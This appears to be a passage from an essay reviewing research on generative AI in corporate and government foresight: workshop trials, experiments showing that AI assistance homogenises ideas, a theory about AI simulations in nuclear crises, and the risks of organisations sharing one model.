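A smaller trial lets us check the range directly. Persson, Amann and colleagues, in *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, ran a day-long workshop on what recycling might look like in 2045 for ten managers of a municipal energy and environmental company in Borås, Sweden. Two groups of managers each built a scenario by choosing one direction for each of seven themes, such as how simple products are to recycle and who handles the waste. ChatGPT 3.5 wrote stories from these scenarios while the managers listened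 to a presentation, and the groups then discussed them.

Six managers answered a survey afterwards. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 4.3 to the statement that ChatGPT had added value and 3.8 to the statement that creating a scenario had given them a sense of ownership. Three of the six thought their own group's scenario captured the future best. Persson and colleagues take this to suggest that people were not biased towards their own work. But there were four scenarios, so someone choosing at random would have picked their own group's a quarter of the time. Six responses are too few to show a bias or rule one out.

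Persson and colleagues describe the two new scenarios as somewhat similar in style and meaning. Much of that similarity came from the managers. The researchers' two example scenarios differed on all seven themes, whereas the groups' choices differed on only three: sorting, responsibility for waste and energy supply. Both groups assumed complex products, more reuse, extensive digital tracking and as much recycling as possible, so ChatGPT could hardly have written two very different futures from their instructions. ChatGPT did help unexpectedly by presenting as good news a trend that some managers had considered bad, and they began to discuss why.

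Ownership seems easier to preserve when people choose the ingredients, although neither project compared this with a workshop where they didn't. Ownership is also a poor measure of how wide a range the scenarios cover. *Envisioning the Future Using Generative AI* (Zoccarato, Toletti and Lettieri, 2025) identifies three ways of using ChatGPT for corporate foresight. Users gave it the whole task, had it expand on what they already believed, or went back and forth between its ideas and their own. A manager who has a model expand on an existing belief may feel strong ownership of the result because it contains nothing new.

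### The argument about nuclear crises

The effect on readers would matter most if they were national leaders with little time to decide. In one theory about nuclear crises, "synthetic foresight" means AI systems that simulate an opponent's intentions and the ways a conflict could escalate. According to the theory, leaders will mistake scenarios for forecasts, and then treat the forecasts as instructions. Fluent and consistent stories would make the confusion worse because they seem objective.

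The theory has three proposed mechanisms. The first is normalisation, in which repeated simulations of an unlikely nuclear war make it a familiar part of military plans. The second is misattribution of intent. For example, a system might classify an ambiguous troop movement as preparation for an attack, and officials could discard more innocent explanations because the system appears certain. The third is a feedback loop in which one side acts on its simulations, the other side's system classifies those actions as hostile, and the simulated crisis helps cause a real one.

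By contrast, the scholars Holmes and Wheeler argue that AI's "detached and unemotional analysis" could help leaders understand an opponent and leave more room for restraint. Even under the theory of synthetic foresight, AI could detect threats earlier, filter out false alarms and give leaders more time.

So far this is a disagreement between theories. The case for synthetic foresight draws on research into automation bias and intelligence failures and illustrates its mechanisms with fictional crises, but it includes no experiment on how leaders respond. A war game about Taiwan that the Carnegie Endowment hosted in 2024 complicates this case. Players delayed their decisions to examine the reasoning behind AI recommendations. Supporters of the theory see danger in the delay too, because a commander may need to act fast, but automation bias would have prevented the players from examining that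 reasoning.

Normalisation is also hard to distinguish from good planning, because governments prepare for improbable disasters so that officials will have thought about them. Familiarity becomes harmful if it leads officials to judge nuclear use as more likely or more acceptable than the evidence warrants. Researchers could test for this by giving some officials a crisis scenario written by a model and others one written by a person. Both groups would list their options and estimate the chance of escalation before and after reading. If those who read the model's scenario listed fewer ways to back down, this would be the first direct support for the theory.

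### Better ideas that resemble each other

Using a model can give each person more ideas while leaving the group with fewer in total. In an invented example, five managers working without a model list four drivers each, with little overlap, so the group has 16 different drivers. With a model, each manager lists nine, but eight of these are the same for everyone and only one is the manager's own, so the group has 8 + 5 = 13. The *Strategy Science* experiment could not have detected this loss, because it counted categories separately for each person.

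Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, observed a similar pattern in fiction. They asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and others could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had received help. Access to one idea raised the novelty rating by 5.4%, and access to five raised it by 8.1%. The writers who scored lowest on a word test of creativity gained the most.

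The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's embedding similarity to the rest of its group was 0.87 points higher with one AI idea and 0.72 points higher with up to five. The scores of the unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that span. Stories were about 5% closer to the AI idea their writers had seen than unaided stories were to a random AI idea on the same topic. Doshi and Hauser call this anchoring, but in a planning meeting it would be closer to fixation, because it affects a story's content rather than an estimate.

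The effect on brainstorming looks much larger. The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* summarises a 2025 paper by Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, who analysed five experiments in which people generated ideas with or without ChatGPT. Variety was significantly lower with ChatGPT in 37 of 45 statistical comparisons. In one task, people invented a toy from a brick and a fan. Among ChatGPT users, 94% of ideas overlapped with another idea, compared with none among people without ChatGPT. Nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

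Axios' *Study* (2025) adds that the researchers used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that GPT-4's ideas were more varied but still much less varied than people's. Both models are now several generations old. The toy task is also an extreme case, because a brick and a fan leave few obvious options and a model tends to choose the same one each time, whereas a scenario has more parts that can differ. People in the comparison group could search the web, so outside help alone does not explain the lack of variety. According to the University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), chatbots expose users to a much narrower range of knowledge than a basic web search does.

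Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier experiments, found that people produce less diverse work with AI than without it, but their estimates of the difference vary. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) found a large difference of 0.86 standard deviations (95% interval 0.40 to 1.33), but from only six results and 1,017 participants. A newer meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer, described by Lee (2026) in *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까*, combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant effect. The newer estimate is probably the better guide because it covers more experiments.

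The effect also depends on how people encounter the model's ideas. In an experiment with more than 800 people from over 40 countries, participants read ideas from ChatGPT or from earlier participants before adding their own. When many of the examples came from ChatGPT, the group's ideas became more varied, although individual ideas were no more creative. Participants also read other people's ideas, which may be why they did not all follow the same suggestion. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports that changing the model's instructions between users can also make their ideas less similar, but that its main test had limited statistical power. In the Futures Wheel study of AI risks, a model's suggestions were associated with more variety on some topics and less on another.

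A planning team has reason to circulate the managers' own scenarios together with the model's. If the managers each consult the same chatbot privately before the meeting, they may arrive with the same suggestion and mistake it for independent agreement.

### What 44 years of conference papers show

If models made people's work more alike, the effect should eventually appear outside the laboratory. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, looked for it in 14,262 papers from CHI, the largest conference on human–computer interaction. They compared 2021–2023 with 2024–2026, when AI tools were widely available to authors. A standard measure of varied vocabulary rose by 18.9%, the largest shift between any two adjacent three-year periods since the conference first met in 1982. Sentence rhythm did not become more uniform.

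Kosch and colleagues also measured the share of four-word phrases that appeared in more than one paper, using samples of equal size from each year. The share had stayed between 0.37% and 0.41% for about a decade. It rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% in 2021–2025 and returned to 0.39% in 2026. One would expect such a rise if papers had become slightly more alike, but it began before authors had these tools and ended when they were probably using them most.

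These results contradict the claim that all AI-assisted writing converges on one style. But they come from a single conference that nearly tripled in size over the period, and Kosch and colleagues could not tell which authors had used a model. By contrast, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports on an analysis of more than 880,000 texts of various kinds, which found that language models were making writing styles more similar while the overall meaning stayed the same.

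Neither result settles the question for scenarios, because both concern how people write, not which ideas they choose. A thousand papers could use varied vocabulary and still all study the same chatbot. Olmo's stories showed this problem on a small scale, as their wording became more varied while their meaning became less varied. To answer the question, researchers would need to collect sets of scenarios that organisations produced before and after adopting language models, and code the scenarios for their drivers and outcomes.

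### When every organisation prepares for the same futures

Similar plans can leave a country less prepared even if each plan has improved. Suppose five ministries write their own scenarios, and each has a 30% chance of missing an important future. If their omissions are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. They then adopt a shared tool that cuts each ministry's chance to 20%. If they now all miss the same futures, the chance that all five miss this one is also 20%, about 80 times as high as before.

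The risk rises even if the ministries are not identical. Suppose each ministry still misses the future 20% of the time, but the tool omits it for everyone 10% of the time and the ministries' other omissions are independent. All five then miss it slightly more than 10% of the time, almost entirely because of the shared omission.

The example makes the old system look better than it was, because officials who share a literature were never independent. Some similarity is also useful, since ministries that expect to respond to a flood together need compatible assumptions about where the water will go. The danger is greater where organisations would otherwise check each other. If a regulator and the companies it supervises test their plans against the same scenarios, neither will notice a failure that those scenarios omit. Competitors can also cause problems by all acting on the same forecast,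 even if it is correct. If every furniture retailer reads that Poles will rent furniture, and they all try to buy the same few leasing firms, the firms' prices will rise and some retailers will pay too much.

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues more broadly that people used earlier technologies mainly to store and find information, but also use language models to reason and to see other points of view, so sharing a model could make their reasoning more alike. Grimmett, in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, summarises the feared result as a loss of collective wisdom and adaptability. The argument is an opinion, and its evidence comes from individuals. No experiment appears to have tested whether organisations that share a model produce more similar scenario sets than organisations that do not.

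Doshi and Hauser compare the problem to a social dilemma. Each writer does better by using the model, but everyone bears the loss of variety. A ministry is in the same position, since rougher, stranger scenarios would mainly benefit government as a whole and do little for its own minister. Better training for individual planners would not change that incentive.

A central foresight office could reduce the overlap between departments' scenarios. It could first collect the drivers of change from every department's set and count how many appear in only one. If 40 of 50 appear in every set, the office could ask each department to write another scenario without the shared language model, starting from something its own staff have seen. The transport ministry might hear from lorry drivers, and the health ministry from night nurses. These scenarios may be less polished than the model's, but the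 office should judge them by whether they contain a future that no other department has.
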